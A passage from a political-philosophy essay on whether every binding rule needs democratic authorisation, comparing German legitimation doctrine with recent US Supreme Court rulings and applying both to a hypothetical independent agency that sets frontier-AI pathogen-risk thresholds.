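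In the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six of the nine justices upheld a scheme under which the FCC collects contributions to a fund. The statute required "sufficient" contributions, which the majority read as setting both a minimum and a maximum, since the FCC may not collect more than the programmes need. Congress had also said whom the fund should help and which services qualified. The majority thought a numerical limit would be a poor test of delegation, because a statute that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would pass while a tightly worded statute without a number would fail.

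The rate also depended on a private company's forecasts of the fund's expenses. The justices accepted this because the FCC appointed the company's board, could revise its figures and made the final decision. They contrasted *Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for others, with a 1940 case in which producers only proposed prices to an agency.

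Consumers' Research complained that the FCC approved the forecasts almost automatically. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a private recommendation is acceptable if it cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". An agency could adopt a committee's pathogen test every year without changing a word and the chain of authority would be legally intact, though this is a weak form of tracing. The majority fairly pointed out that frequent approval may only mean that the two bodies talked beforehand or that the private task is narrow. But an agency that lacks the staff to check a test also approves it frequently, and the rule treats that agency the same way.

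The lower court had found the arrangement unconstitutional because it combined a broad grant of power to the FCC with a further grant to the company. The justices rejected this argument, holding that the limits on delegation to agencies and to private bodies concern different problems, so nearly violating one does not make nearly violating the other any worse. German judges would reason differently because they assess the strands together, so a vague statute counts for more against a decision when the person deciding is also far from parliament.

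### The American chain through the president

The American equivalent of the personal strand links officials to an elected president. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which makes and enforces consumer protection rules. By statute, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and said that Slaughter's service did not fit the administration's priorities.

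On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the protection from dismissal was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection. Chief Justice Roberts relied on James Madison's 1789 argument for a "chain of dependence", in which junior officials depend on their superiors, those superiors on the president, and the president on the community. On this reasoning, agencies that write binding rules under a statute exercise executive power, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who run them.

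Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, argued that Congress and presidents had long agreed to keep some decisions at a distance from partisan politics, including those about nuclear energy and chemical hazards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), dozens of agencies have similar removal protections, which now look legally insecure. Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts, or take back some of the powers it gave away.

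The central bank is an exception in America too. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, a 5–4 majority upheld removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve. According to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026), Roberts cited the Founders' belief that monetary policy should be free of political interference. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as narrow and stresses that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. The German court defended its central bank partly with evidence about how independent banks perform, while the American majority relied on a distinct historical tradition. A new kind of regulator could one day produce the sort of evidence the German court used, but it could not claim a tradition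 dating from the eighteenth century.

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority in *Slaughter* but worried about its consequences. Congress had given commissions broad rulemaking powers, perhaps because it expected them to be independent, and the president now controls those powers. Congress granted them by simple majorities but may need two-thirds of each chamber to take them back, because the president can veto the bill. Gorsuch called this a ratchet and urged the Court to enforce the limits on delegation more strictly.

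Gorsuch's point reveals a weakness in tracing a rule to the people through a president. An order from an agency head whom the president can dismiss can be traced to voters, and *Slaughter* strengthens that link. But the same ruling makes it harder for the legislature to take back the power it delegated. The German court treats parliament's power to amend or repeal as compensation for lost influence, but that power is much less useful where a president can veto legislation.

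### An imagined AI safety agency

Suppose Germany creates an independent AI safety agency. The Bundestag, its national parliament, elects five directors for single seven-year terms, and no minister can give them instructions. The agency's founding statute requires them to prevent "unacceptable risk" from frontier models. The directors decide how much help with a pathogen a model may give, design the test and stop the release of models that fail.

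When the Bundesverfassungsgericht examined independent national banking supervisors in 2019, it asked first whether democratic influence over them had dropped, then whether there were objective reasons for the drop, and then whether it was compensated for. Parliament elects the AI agency's directors, which gives them full personal legitimation. Their factual legitimation is weak, because the statute does not specify whether they should judge a model by the relative or the absolute rise in novices' success, and no minister can intervene.

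The agency's defenders must then justify its independence. They can point to the conflict of interest that the Court of Justice identified in the privacy case, because ministers who buy AI systems or seek AI investment may go easy on developers. This is a better reason than expertise, since a ministry can also employ biologists. Defenders might also compare the agency to a central bank, but nobody has evidence about independent AI regulators comparable to the research on monetary policy. Judges could still decide that the amount of danger a country accepts is too politically significant to leave to the agency's directors.

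Compensation would be uneven. A developer could challenge a ban in court, but a phrase like "unacceptable risk" gives judges little basis for reviewing it. People who thought the threshold too lenient might find it harder to bring a case at all. The directors could report to the Bundestag every year, but a committee might need to hear some details of pathogen tests in private because they would have to stay secret. The Bundestag could also amend the statute whenever it disliked the results.

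This agency could well fail the test, but redrafting the statute would help considerably. The Bundestag could set the threshold and list the grounds for exceptions in the statute, leaving the directors to decide how to test safeguards. The directors might then choose how many attempts a safeguard must withstand, and a judge could ask whether that number served parliament's purpose. However, parliament would have to revisit the threshold as models and evidence changed.

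The result would also change if AI companies named two of the five directors. Becker describes a "double majority" rule for mixed bodies. Members with a democratic chain must form a majority of the body, and a majority of them must support the decision. If the two company directors and one of parliament's three voted to relax the threshold, they would win by three votes to two, but the decision would break the rule because only one of parliament's directors had supported it. The same three could still block a stricter threshold, and Becker acknowledges that a double majority does not prevent this.

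An American version of the agency might lose its independence even with the redrafting that might protect it in Germany. *Slaughter* suggests that, because the agency makes binding rules and stops releases, the president could dismiss its directors at will, however carefully Congress had drafted the statute. The original vague mandate, which might fail in Germany, might survive in the United States because the Supreme Court has almost always found an intelligible principle.

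### Whether a matter of degree is still the strong claim

Under the unitary legitimation thesis, it seems that a rule either traces to a popular decision or does not. German judges treat the link as a matter of degree, and they accept a weaker one if there is a good reason for it and some compensation for the weakness. Their approach sounds closer to the democratic thesis, which leaves room for institutions that serve values other than political equality. The Bundesverfassungsgericht, for example, accepts stable money as a value that can justify a real loss of popular control.

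Even so, the German test is still a version of the strong claim, because every official act must reach a minimum level by itself. The self-appointing council that makes rules of evidence could be acceptable under the democratic thesis, but it would fail the German test because neither an appointment nor a statute links its rules to the voters.

This difference will last only if the minimum stays firm. Judicial review and parliamentary oversight can protect a link to the voters but cannot create one. Judges who review an agency can enforce parliament's choices only if parliament has made some, and parliament does not adopt a rule merely by having the power to repeal it. If courts accepted review and oversight as complete substitutes for a mandate, they would uphold almost any rule that parliament tolerated. Becker saw this danger in the water-boards decision. The later insistence on a minimum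 and a justification only partly removes it, because the Court has never said exactly where the minimum lies.

German law is stricter than the thesis in another respect. Kyritsis's wording allows the commission with open-ended authority over AI, but German judges would object to its lack of guidance and to the political weight of its tasks. They also require the Bundestag to keep "functions and powers of substantial political significance" when it transfers authority to the EU, which is close to what the democratic thesis demands. German constitutional law therefore requires both that each official act have its own link to the voters and that parliament still have important matters to decide.

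## The argument for popular authorisation of every rule

German judges look for a link to the voters behind every official act because their constitution requires one. A country choosing its institutions afresh would need a moral reason to be so strict, and the best available reason is political equality. The argument goes like this:

1. Whoever writes a binding rule exercises power over the people who live under it.
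2. No citizen should have more say over that power than any other.
3. Only a process with popular credentials gives citizens an equal say.
4. Therefore every binding rule needs popular credentials.

If "binding" means having general legal force, the conclusion restates the unitary legitimation thesis. If a court enforced the self-appointed biologists' pathogen threshold, they would decide how much danger everyone else must accept and how long patients wait for research that a withheld model might have sped up. A citizen who finds the threshold too lax can write to the biologists, but only they can vote on it. According to the argument, this wrongs the citizen even if the threshold is good. Popular authorisation would correct the wrong because the biologists' power would then come from a decision in which everyone counted equally.

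Some binding rules may not be exercises of power in a sense that matters. A law that makes everyone drive on the left binds millions of people, but few of them care who chose the left, since either side works if everyone keeps to it. Some frontier standards, such as a common format for incident reports, are similar. A defender of popular authorisation can concede these cases without weakening the argument much. The pathogen threshold is different because people want different things from it, and whoever sets it decides whose wishes prevail.

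### How far the philosophers of equality go

The link between equality and voting has able defenders, but the three considered here all stop before the conclusion.

Bellamy starts from the premise that people disagree in good faith even about basic rights, because they have led different lives and weigh evidence differently. Philosophers have no agreed method for showing who is right, yet people still need one common rule. If everyone's interests are equally affected, and each person is the best guardian of their own interests, fairness requires that everyone have an equal part in the decision. Majority voting provides this without favouring any position, since people can vote for whatever they like and for any reason. Bellamy would also include people in the decisions of any body powerful enough to dominate them, including large corporations.

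However, Bellamy claims that people have equal stakes only "over the long term and taking into account the full range of decisions". Stakes in a single rule are rarely equal. A pathogen threshold matters more to a developer with one product, or to someone whose illness the model might help cure, than to most people. The fairness argument therefore supports equal votes over a country's law as a whole better than it supports a vote on each rule. Bellamy is also mainly concerned with who has the final say on constitutional rights, and people can have the final say over a rule they never authorised.

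In *Rule Over None II* (2014), Niko Kolodny traces the value of democracy to an interest in not being anyone's inferior. Citizens with less opportunity than others to influence the law are, to that extent, beneath them, so rule by a committee might be objectionable even if the committee is wise and kind. But Kolodny thinks a hierarchy is less troubling if people can leave it, if it covers only part of their lives, or if they control it together as equals. Employees can more easily accept a boss's authority, for example, when they and the boss have equal votes over employment law. By the same reasoning, citizens could accept a standards committee that their parliament can overrule, even if parliament never authorised its rules.

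In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people's interests as equally important, in a way that people can see. Everyone's judgement is biased towards their own interests and limited by their own experience, so those without a vote have good reason to suspect that others will neglect their interests. An equal vote publicly affirms people's equal status, even when they lose. But in an earlier book, *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Christiano has citizens choose society's aims and leaves much of the work of finding the means to politicians, officials and experts.

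All three thus make a strong case for equal say over the legal system, but a further step is needed to show that people must have equal say over each rule in it. A defender could reply that the system consists of rules, and that if a self-appointed body writes one of them, its members have more say than others over that part of everyone's life, which equal votes on other subjects do not make up for. This reply is persuasive for a rule with grave and irreversible effects, such as the pathogen threshold, but much less so for a minor rule that parliament could change next month.

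Kolodny's account also raises a problem for the claim that *only* a process with popular credentials gives equal say. A lottery would meet the requirement that no one have more influence than anyone else. Officials could draw 100 citizens at random to set the threshold, giving every citizen the same chance of being chosen. But someone has to decide to hold the lottery, frame the question and give the answer legal force. A developer that did all this would keep much of the power for itself, while an elected parliament that did it would give the citizens' decision popular credentials.

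### The value choice inside a technical threshold

Defenders of expert standards could accept the whole argument but deny that it applies to technical thresholds. On their view, parliament made the political choice when it banned dangerous models, and testers only determine which models are dangerous. To apply to AI, the argument therefore needs the further premise that technical thresholds involve value choices.

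An invented example shows why this premise is plausible. Of 1,000 models awaiting release, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. Regulators can use a strict test or a lax one.

| | Strict test | Lax test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 10 |
| Safe models held back | 180 | 18 |
| Total mistakes | 181 | 28 |

The strict test catches nine more dangerous models and delays 162 more safe ones. If *m* is the harm from missing one dangerous model and *d* is the harm from delaying one safe model, the strict test does less harm when

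*m* + 180*d* < 10*m* + 18*d*, which simplifies to *m* > 18*d*.

The strict test is better only if missing one dangerous model is worse than 18 needless delays. Choosing a test by accuracy doesn't avoid that judgement. The lax test is more accurate, classifying about 972 models correctly compared with about 819 for the strict test. But this comparison counts every mistake equally, so it treats missing a dangerous model as no worse than one needless delay, which is strange if the danger is a pandemic.

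Better measurement can inform the choice between the tests but cannot settle it. If only 10 of the 1,000 models are dangerous and the error rates stay the same, the strict test catches on average 0.9 more dangerous models and holds back 178.2 more safe ones, so the break-even point rises from 18 delays to 198. Facts about how common dangerous models are can therefore change which test is better. Researchers could also estimate how many people a missed model would kill and how many would die waiting for a delayed medicine. But no experiment can determine how to weigh a small chance of a catastrophe against a steady series of smaller losses that fall on different people.

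Older industries decide publicly how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation standard that failures preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger safeguards when a model can do certain things. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability is a proxy for risk that leaves out the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold still implies a judgement about acceptable danger, but one that outsiders cannot easily find and dispute.

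Companies have largely made this judgement for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Engineers can estimate a risk, but calling it intolerable is a judgement about what people should have to put up with. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI technologists are trying to set risk tolerances alone, whereas in the United States elected representatives, regulators and experts have historically shaped such thresholds together. That history supports a public role more clearly than it supports a vote on each number. The one-in-a-billion figure, for example, comes from a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration document, not a statute.

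### Choices that really are technical

Not every decision in a standard is political. The laboratory temperature at which a harmless stand-in organism grows is a matter of fact. Once someone has chosen the tolerable failure rate and the standard of proof for a safeguard, testers can calculate how many attempts without a failure they need. Even Bogiatzis-Gibbons, who argues for far-reaching democratic control of AI in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, does not want the public to guide every technical decision.

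One way to find the boundary is to ask whether two competent people who agreed on all the facts could reasonably choose differently. Suppose a laboratory invents a third test that misses one dangerous model, like the strict test, and holds back only 18 safe ones, like the lax test. It is at least as good as the other two on both counts, so if it has no other drawbacks, choosing it is a technical decision. If it costs 50 times as much, or requires access to users' private conversations, people could again reasonably disagree about whether to use it.

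The premise is therefore true of many thresholds but not of every detail in a standard, and a defender should give up the broader version. This weakens the argument only slightly, because deciding a detail on which no reasonable person could differ involves hardly any power. The authority to carry out a public decision can include deciding such details.

A harder problem is who decides which choices are technical. If the experts do, they set the limits of their own mandate. Bogiatzis-Gibbons borrows the term "subpolitics" for disputes that specialists, such as data scientists or members of standards bodies, argue out among themselves. Their shared methods and standards of evidence often settle these disputes, and people without the right qualifications never take part. The specialists may honestly believe they are only measuring. Christiano's division between aims and means has a similar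 weakness, because a means to one aim often harms another, as the test that reads private conversations would.

### The example of private law

Private law, which includes property, contract and compensation for injury, is the strongest counterexample to the claim that every binding rule needs popular authorisation. In common law countries, judges developed most of its general principles. Rosen (2021), in *The Role of Democracy in Private Law*, explains that legislatures intervene in particular relationships, such as employment and tenancy, but seldom reopen the general rules. Interest groups have little reason to ask them to, because it is hard to predict who would gain from changing rules that apply to everyone. Lawyers also control many of the statutes that do pass. A law commission proposes the change, specialists draft it, and the legislators who debate it are disproportionately lawyers.

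If every binding rule needs popular authorisation, much of the contract and negligence law that judges develop is suspect. Few people believe this, and Rosen argues that they are right not to, even though he accepts that private law is political and affects who has wealth and opportunity. He defends the role of legal professionals in making this law on two grounds. First, courts hear from the people in a relationship and so attend to what they owe each other, while legislators tend to use the relationship to serve wider social goals. Second, the general rules that judges make demand fairly little of people, which leaves them room to pursue their own projects and attachments.

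Rosen's defence shows that the conclusion is too broad, unless its defenders are willing to condemn much ordinary law. But it gives little support to unauthorised AI standards, because frontier standards mostly lack the features that justify an exception for private law. A pathogen threshold, for example, spreads danger over people who have never dealt with the developer, rather than settling what two parties owe each other. Rosen thinks democratic legislation is better for weighing interests across a whole society, and he would regard private law left entirely to judges and lawyers as illegitimate.

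Some defenders might instead deny that private law is an exception. Section 22.2 of California's Civil Code makes English common law the rule of decision in the state's courts, except where it conflicts with the constitution or statutes. Defenders can thus trace California's judge-made private law to an elected legislature in one step. But this provision probably doesn't give Californians much say over contract law.

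### When the authorisation is remote

The same doubt applies to AI. Voters elect a parliament, which passes a statute against "unacceptable risk". The statute creates an agency, the agency appoints a committee, and the committee chooses the lax test. The authority for every step traces back to the voters, yet no voter or representative has ever considered whether one missed model is worse than 18 delays. If citizens have an equal say under this arrangement, it seems to be worth very little.

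Part of the objection rests on confusing an equal say with a large one. Even in a referendum, each person in a country of 50 million voters would have an equal but tiny influence over the threshold. But this answers only part of the objection, because the committee's members do have more say than everyone else. Their authority comes from a fair election, but they decide how to use it.

A legislature's vote may also show little about what its members support. Rosen distinguishes endorsement from indifference. When elected members pass a bill that lawyers prepared and hardly anyone else examined, the statute has formal authority but little of what makes democratic legislation valuable. Similarly, a parliament that has never discussed the pathogen threshold cannot be assumed to endorse it.

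The best reply is to require a more specific authorisation, in which Parliament makes the value choice itself and leaves the measurements to others. In the invented example, Parliament might instruct the agency to treat one missed dangerous model as 50 times as bad as one needless delay. Since 50 is more than 18, the agency would have to use the strict test. If later evidence showed that only 10 models in 1,000 were dangerous, the same instruction would require the lax test, because 50 is less than 198. Parliament would not have voted on either test, but its instruction would determine the choice both times, and experts could update the facts without making the value judgement.

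Real legislation would seldom be this precise. Legislators may be unwilling to put a number on such a comparison, and a single number would not distinguish a delayed toy from a delayed cancer drug. They could still rank the harms, vote on a few worked cases, or fix a maximum risk, as aviation and nuclear regulators have done. Any of these would give citizens more say than the words "unacceptable risk" do. Each would also require more than Kyritsis's wording of the thesis does and come closer to the German chain of legitimation.

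This reply saves the equality argument by changing its conclusion. People who answer to the voters would have to make the important value choices in binding rules, but the details that follow from those choices would need only ordinary delegation. This version is easier to defend than the original and would still rule out much of current practice, in which developers choose their own thresholds under broad statutory duties.

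### Whom people want to write the rules

If equality requires public authorship, one might expect the public to want it. The fullest recent evidence is in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. The proposals varied in whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, whether the aim was safety or innovation, and whether the rules were national or international.

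Respondents cared much more about whether rules put safety ahead of innovation than about who developed them. Prioritising safety made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to win, while having governments develop the rules added only about 3 points. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments, those in Brazil slightly preferred firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. For workplace AI, the pooled sample showed no clear preference between governments and firms.

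Even the 3-point gap is not very reliable. Lundgren and Tallberg presented the three subjects in random order. Compared with the first set of questions, the preference for governments was 4 points stronger in the second and about 3 points stronger in the third. This implies that people had almost no preference when they first answered. The survey also grouped legislatures, ministries and agencies as "government authorities", so it cannot show whether people want elected bodies to authorise each rule.

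Americans give a similarly mixed answer when they can choose more than one rule-maker. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey in which 54% wanted the government to create rules for AI companies and 53% wanted companies to create a shared set together. Only 16% thought each company should write its own. Independent experts were the most popular choice to run safety tests, at 72%, ahead of both government and industry.

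These figures measure perceived legitimacy, and even stronger figures would not settle the moral question. If preferences conferred the right to rule, technology firms might have a slightly better claim to write AI rules in Brazil than in Germany, and could lose it with the next survey. People may also favour governments because they expect better rules from them, not because they think firms have no right to make rules. A survey is also no substitute for a vote. The researchers gave some answers in India about 60 times the weight of others to correct for having too few respondents with little schooling. This is sound statistics, but weighting votes this way in an election would violate the equality on which the argument depends.

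## The argument for requiring only a consequential role

The case against the unitary legitimation thesis rests on the separation of powers, the principle that different institutions should hold different parts of the state's power. In outline, Kyritsis argues:

1. A legitimate state must respect several values, including political equality, the rule of law, impartiality, efficiency, stability and checks on power.
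2. Any one institution can serve only a few of these values well.
3. A state should therefore divide power among institutions with different designs, some of which will not represent the people.
4. Political equality then requires elected bodies to have a consequential role in the whole, but it does not require every general rule to trace back to a popular decision.

Judges who had to win an election every two years would answer closely to voters but might find it hard to rule for an unpopular defendant. States therefore give judges independence to make them impartial. They also put officials under a chain of command to make them efficient. Kyritsis calls a legal order that combines such institutions "polyphonic", like music with several independent melodies. An order that drew all its authority from the people's will would risk being "oppressively monophonic", with too little protection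 against the abuse of power.

The step from 3 to 4 is the hardest to defend. Parliament could divide power among a dozen independent bodies by statute, and all their rules would still have indirect popular authorisation. Kyritsis must also show that an elected institution must sometimes yield to an independent one, which is hard to guarantee if the independent one exists only by parliament's permission. This is a strong point about bodies that restrain the legislature. But a committee that sets a pathogen threshold restrains developers, and a statute authorising it would not make it less effective. The argument shows that some law can be legitimate without popular authorisation, but it gives little reason to go without it for AI standards.

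### Tracing as a preference

Kyritsis also rejects a weaker version of the tracing view, that laws with popular credentials are always preferable, other things being equal, even if a weighty consideration can sometimes override them. Concentrated power is so dangerous that nobody can judge a law without also looking at the political order around it. Suppose parliament lets the leader of the governing party decide, without appeal, which companies may release frontier models. Every licence would trace to the voters, but the leader could use the licences to punish companies that helped the opposition. Kyritsis argues that even where courts cannot overturn statutes, a system is legitimate only if it makes enough room for the other values.

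This reply shows that popular credentials are not enough, but the softer claim holds only that a lack of them always counts against a law. Someone can believe that while also assessing the whole system. The remaining disagreement is over whether elected bodies start with an advantage that others must overcome. They do on the softer claim, whereas Kyritsis gives no institution such an advantage. In *Justifying constitutional review in the legitimacy register*, Kyritsis (2020) writes, "Granting a power to any official requires a justification." On this view, elected legislators need one too, and representation supplies it. On either view, anyone who wants experts to set the pathogen threshold has to explain why they should have that power.

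### How an unelected body earns a task

According to Kyritsis, the explanation has to begin with an institution's characteristics, such as its membership and the way it makes decisions, and show why they suit it to the task. Kyritsis calls this match a "purposive interrelation". The whole argument depends on the condition that an unelected body may take on a task only if its design gives it a virtue that the task needs. Otherwise, premise 3 would justify any unelected body that added another voice.

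The virtue has to come from the design rather than from whoever is in office. A committee may have brilliant and honest members this year, but if a company can replace them next year, the public cannot rely on their honesty. Kyritsis argues in *Constitutional Law as Legitimacy-Enhancer* that legitimacy requires guarantees that government will act justifiably "reliably and systematically", since people owe it obedience over the long term and governments can change for the worse.

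A body can also be qualified for one task but not another. Laboratory specialists are well placed to design a test of whether a model helps novices, but nothing in their training or selection equips them to decide how many delayed medicines to accept in exchange for a safer threshold. Being unelected is not a virtue in itself. A committee that takes no instructions from ministers still lacks independence from the companies it regulates if its members work for them.

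Even if a body suits a task well, that may not be enough to justify giving it the task. An elected body might suit it better, and Kyritsis adds that a state may have to give up some good ideas because carrying them out would weaken a useful limit on its power. A similar thought, Kyritsis notes, often motivates the wish to control administrative agencies.

### Expertise, speed and insulation

People who want to delegate AI rules usually appeal to expertise first. In *Unelected Power*, a lecture on his book of that name, former Bank of England deputy governor Paul Tucker (2018) calls expertise "necessary but not sufficient" for handing power to an independent agency, because an expert body could give its advice in public and leave the decision to a politician. For example, biologists could report how much a model helps novices, and a minister could then set the limit and defend it.

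Elected officials could not make every decision themselves, because a legislature has no time to vote on each revision of a laboratory protocol. This is a good reason to delegate protocols, but the legislature could delegate them to a ministry as easily as to an independent agency.

Speed is a weaker reason for requiring only a consequential role than it seems. The European standards committees took almost three and a half years to get from the Commission's request to the first published reference under the AI Act. In that time the European Parliament and the Council passed the Act, which they had been working on since 2021, and then amended it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees, because moving a date in a statute is easier than agreeing on a technical test, but it does show that unelected bodies are not inherently fast. An agency with a small board and full-time staff might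 be fast, though.

Urgency also justifies only a temporary power. Parliament could let an agency halt a release immediately, with the order lapsing after 90 days unless elected officials confirmed it. Tucker's advice on emergencies is similar. He says legislators should settle in advance what happens when an agency reaches the limits of its powers in a disaster, and an agency should consult elected politicians before doing something that is legal but that no legislator contemplated.

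Insulation from short-term pressure is the most promising of the three reasons, and the main one for making central banks independent. A government may promise low inflation and then cut interest rates before an election to create a brief boom. Workers and businesses that expect this raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets inflation with no lasting gain. The promise is easier to believe when ministers cannot instruct the central bank. Tucker (2020) argues in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* that central bankers will keep the promise only if they value the esteem that comes from delivering their mandate more than popularity or their next job, a condition economists often leave out.

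Governments could easily face the same temptation over AI. A minister might promise to keep dangerous models off the market, then relent when a national company has one ready and a foreign rival has just released its own. Developers who expect this have less reason to pay for safeguards. An independent agency could make the promise more credible, but its staff may want respect, and later jobs, from people at the AI companies. In that case, wanting esteem would lead them away from their mandate, even though it keeps central bankers to theirs.

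### Whether AI safety resembles price stability

Tucker points out that most of government has trouble making credible promises, so that problem alone cannot justify independence. His book sets seven conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints. Tucker had central banks and other public agencies in mind, and the discussion below extends his test to AI.

| Tucker's condition | Price stability | Safety of frontier models |
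|---|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal. | They can set a target, such as 2% inflation a year. | "Safe" has no agreed unit, although some narrower goals do. |
| Public preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost. | Most people dislike high inflation. | Most people want to avoid a catastrophe but disagree about what to give up for it. |
| Government has trouble committing to a settled policy. | A boom before an election is tempting. | An early release by a national company is tempting. |
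| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge them. | Interest rates have a long record. | Tests and safeguards are new, and outsiders often lack access to the models. |
| The agency makes no big choices about values, distribution or political power. | Rate changes affect savers and borrowers differently, but mostly as a side effect. | A threshold directly sets how much danger some people bear for the benefit of others. |
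| The legislature can oversee the agency and the policy. | Inflation figures appear every month. | Successful prevention leaves little to see, and some test results must stay secret. |
| Society can reward officials with esteem. | Central bankers have an established profession. | The profession is young and close to the industry. |

AI regulation has much the same commitment problem as central banking, but its results are harder to measure. Legislators can see within months whether a central bank is missing its target. An AI regulator has to prevent events that may be very rare, so a decade without one is weak evidence that the regulator is doing its job well. Suppose a careful agency keeps the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 0.1%, and a careless one lets it rise to 1%. The chance of ten years without such a pandemic is about 99% under the careful agency (0.999^10) and about 90%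 under the careless one (0.99^10). If a legislator at first thought the country was equally likely to have either agency, ten years without a pandemic would make them only about 52% confident that it had the careful one.

Financial stability is a closer comparison, because banking crises are also rare. Tucker proposes defining the goal as resilience, meaning that the financial system should keep providing its core services under stress. Politicians should decide, or at least approve, how much stress it must withstand. A legislature could likewise require a model's safeguards to survive a fixed number of attempts by skilled attackers, and check each year whether the agency had enforced that requirement. However, resistance to attack is only a proxy. Inflation is close to what people want a central bank to control, whereas an AI agency could meet its target while people used models to cause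 harm in ways the test did not cover.

Secrecy makes oversight even harder. Tucker complains that many bank supervisors have vague objectives and refuse to disclose the condition of the banks they supervise, so nobody can hold the supervisors to account until a bank fails. He calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it incompatible with democratic values. An agency that told parliament only that its confidential pathogen tests had gone well would be running much the same kind of regime.

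AI safety as a whole therefore lacks the settled, measurable goal that price stability gives a central bank. An agency with a mandate to prevent "unacceptable risk" would fail Tucker's conditions on the goal and on value choices, and Tucker remarks that committing to something vague "is hardly commitment at all". Narrower tasks, such as checking safeguards against a standard that parliament has set, are much more likely to meet the conditions. Tucker thinks political control is the sensible arrangement for tasks that cannot meet them.

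Economists dispute the case for central bank independence. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told Tucker in 2017 that the argument for independence loses its force when inflation is too low, and that it might no longer justify independence in its current form. Tucker replied that politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus needed after 2008, because it was unpopular with savers, who tend to vote. Whoever is right, an institution can stop suiting its task when conditions change. Frontier models change faster than monetary systems, so a legislature that delegates AI rules should review more often whether the institution it chose still suits the task.

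Tucker's conditions also demand more popular control than the democratic thesis does. His central bank "exists at the assembly's pleasure", and the legislature sets its objective after public debate. Tucker considers a valid statute necessary but far from sufficient to make the delegation legitimate. One can therefore agree with Kyritsis that credentials are not enough and still want parliament to authorise every AI regulator.

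### Himmelreich's case against wider participation

Even if parliament sets the goals and agencies fill in the details, citizens may still ask to help write the rules directly. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation answers no real demand for legitimation, duplicates existing governance, and uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also argues that it is morally short-sighted, creates oversights of its own, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt the calls for it. He would rather make administration and the executive more democratic.

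Himmelreich argues for improving the institutions that govern everything instead of putting each AI rule to a popular vote. This fits the democratic thesis, but it does not refute the unitary thesis, which requires authorisation rather than participation.

The complaint that wider participation duplicates existing governance is persuasive where that governance works. But as of October 2026 the EU had still not officially requested standards for general-purpose models, so wider participation there would hardly duplicate a finished public process. The complaint about resources is harder to answer, because developers can pay people to attend every meeting on a technical standard, while a patients' group may have one volunteer. Opening more meetings could widen the gap between them. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) answer eight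 common sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions, but they accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

### Lafont on blind deference

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a deeper objection. In her view, citizens who must simply accept whatever experts decide have stopped governing themselves. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she describes deference as politically blind when people have no reason to expect the decision-maker to choose what they would choose themselves, given their own values and the relevant information. Consenting to the arrangement doesn't solve the problem, she argues, because citizens who authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy, even if they can later change their minds. Her objection therefore applies to a vague delegation by parliament as much as to a committee that nobody authorised.

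*Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* replies that deference to technical experts is not blind, because people can give a reason for it, which is that experts know more. Lafont's distinctions largely answer this reply. Experts' greater knowledge is a reason to defer to them, but it does not ensure that they share the public's priorities. A biologist may know exactly how much a model helps novices, yet care far less than most patients do about delays to new medicines.

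Lafont thinks citizens need not understand technical subjects such as biology if they have reason to think that the decisions serve their goals. In *A militant defence of democracy*, Lafont (2020) argues that experts may set interest rates if citizens have first settled the aims and priorities through an inclusive political process. Similarly, doctors and economists could describe the hard choices in the pandemic, but they had no right to make them for everyone else. Her position on central banks is therefore close to Tucker's, although she argues from self-government and he argues from the design of institutions.

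A defender of the polyphonic order can accept most of this but object that, for some tasks, agreement with the public's values is the wrong thing to look for in a decision-maker. When a developer appeals against a fine, both the developer and the public need someone who will apply the rule impartially, even when most people want the developer to lose. Choosing the pathogen threshold, however, is largely a value choice, so Lafont's objection succeeds there unless elected representatives have made that choice or given clear instructions for it.

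Clear instructions may not be enough if experts also shape the options. *The expertocratic shortcut* criticises Lafont for overlooking scientific experts who expect politicians to defer to them and accept their agenda. A committee might offer parliament two lenient thresholds, and would then have largely made the choice before parliament voted. Legislators need advisers of their own, or at least the committee's reasons for leaving out the stricter options.

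### Vagueness and accumulation

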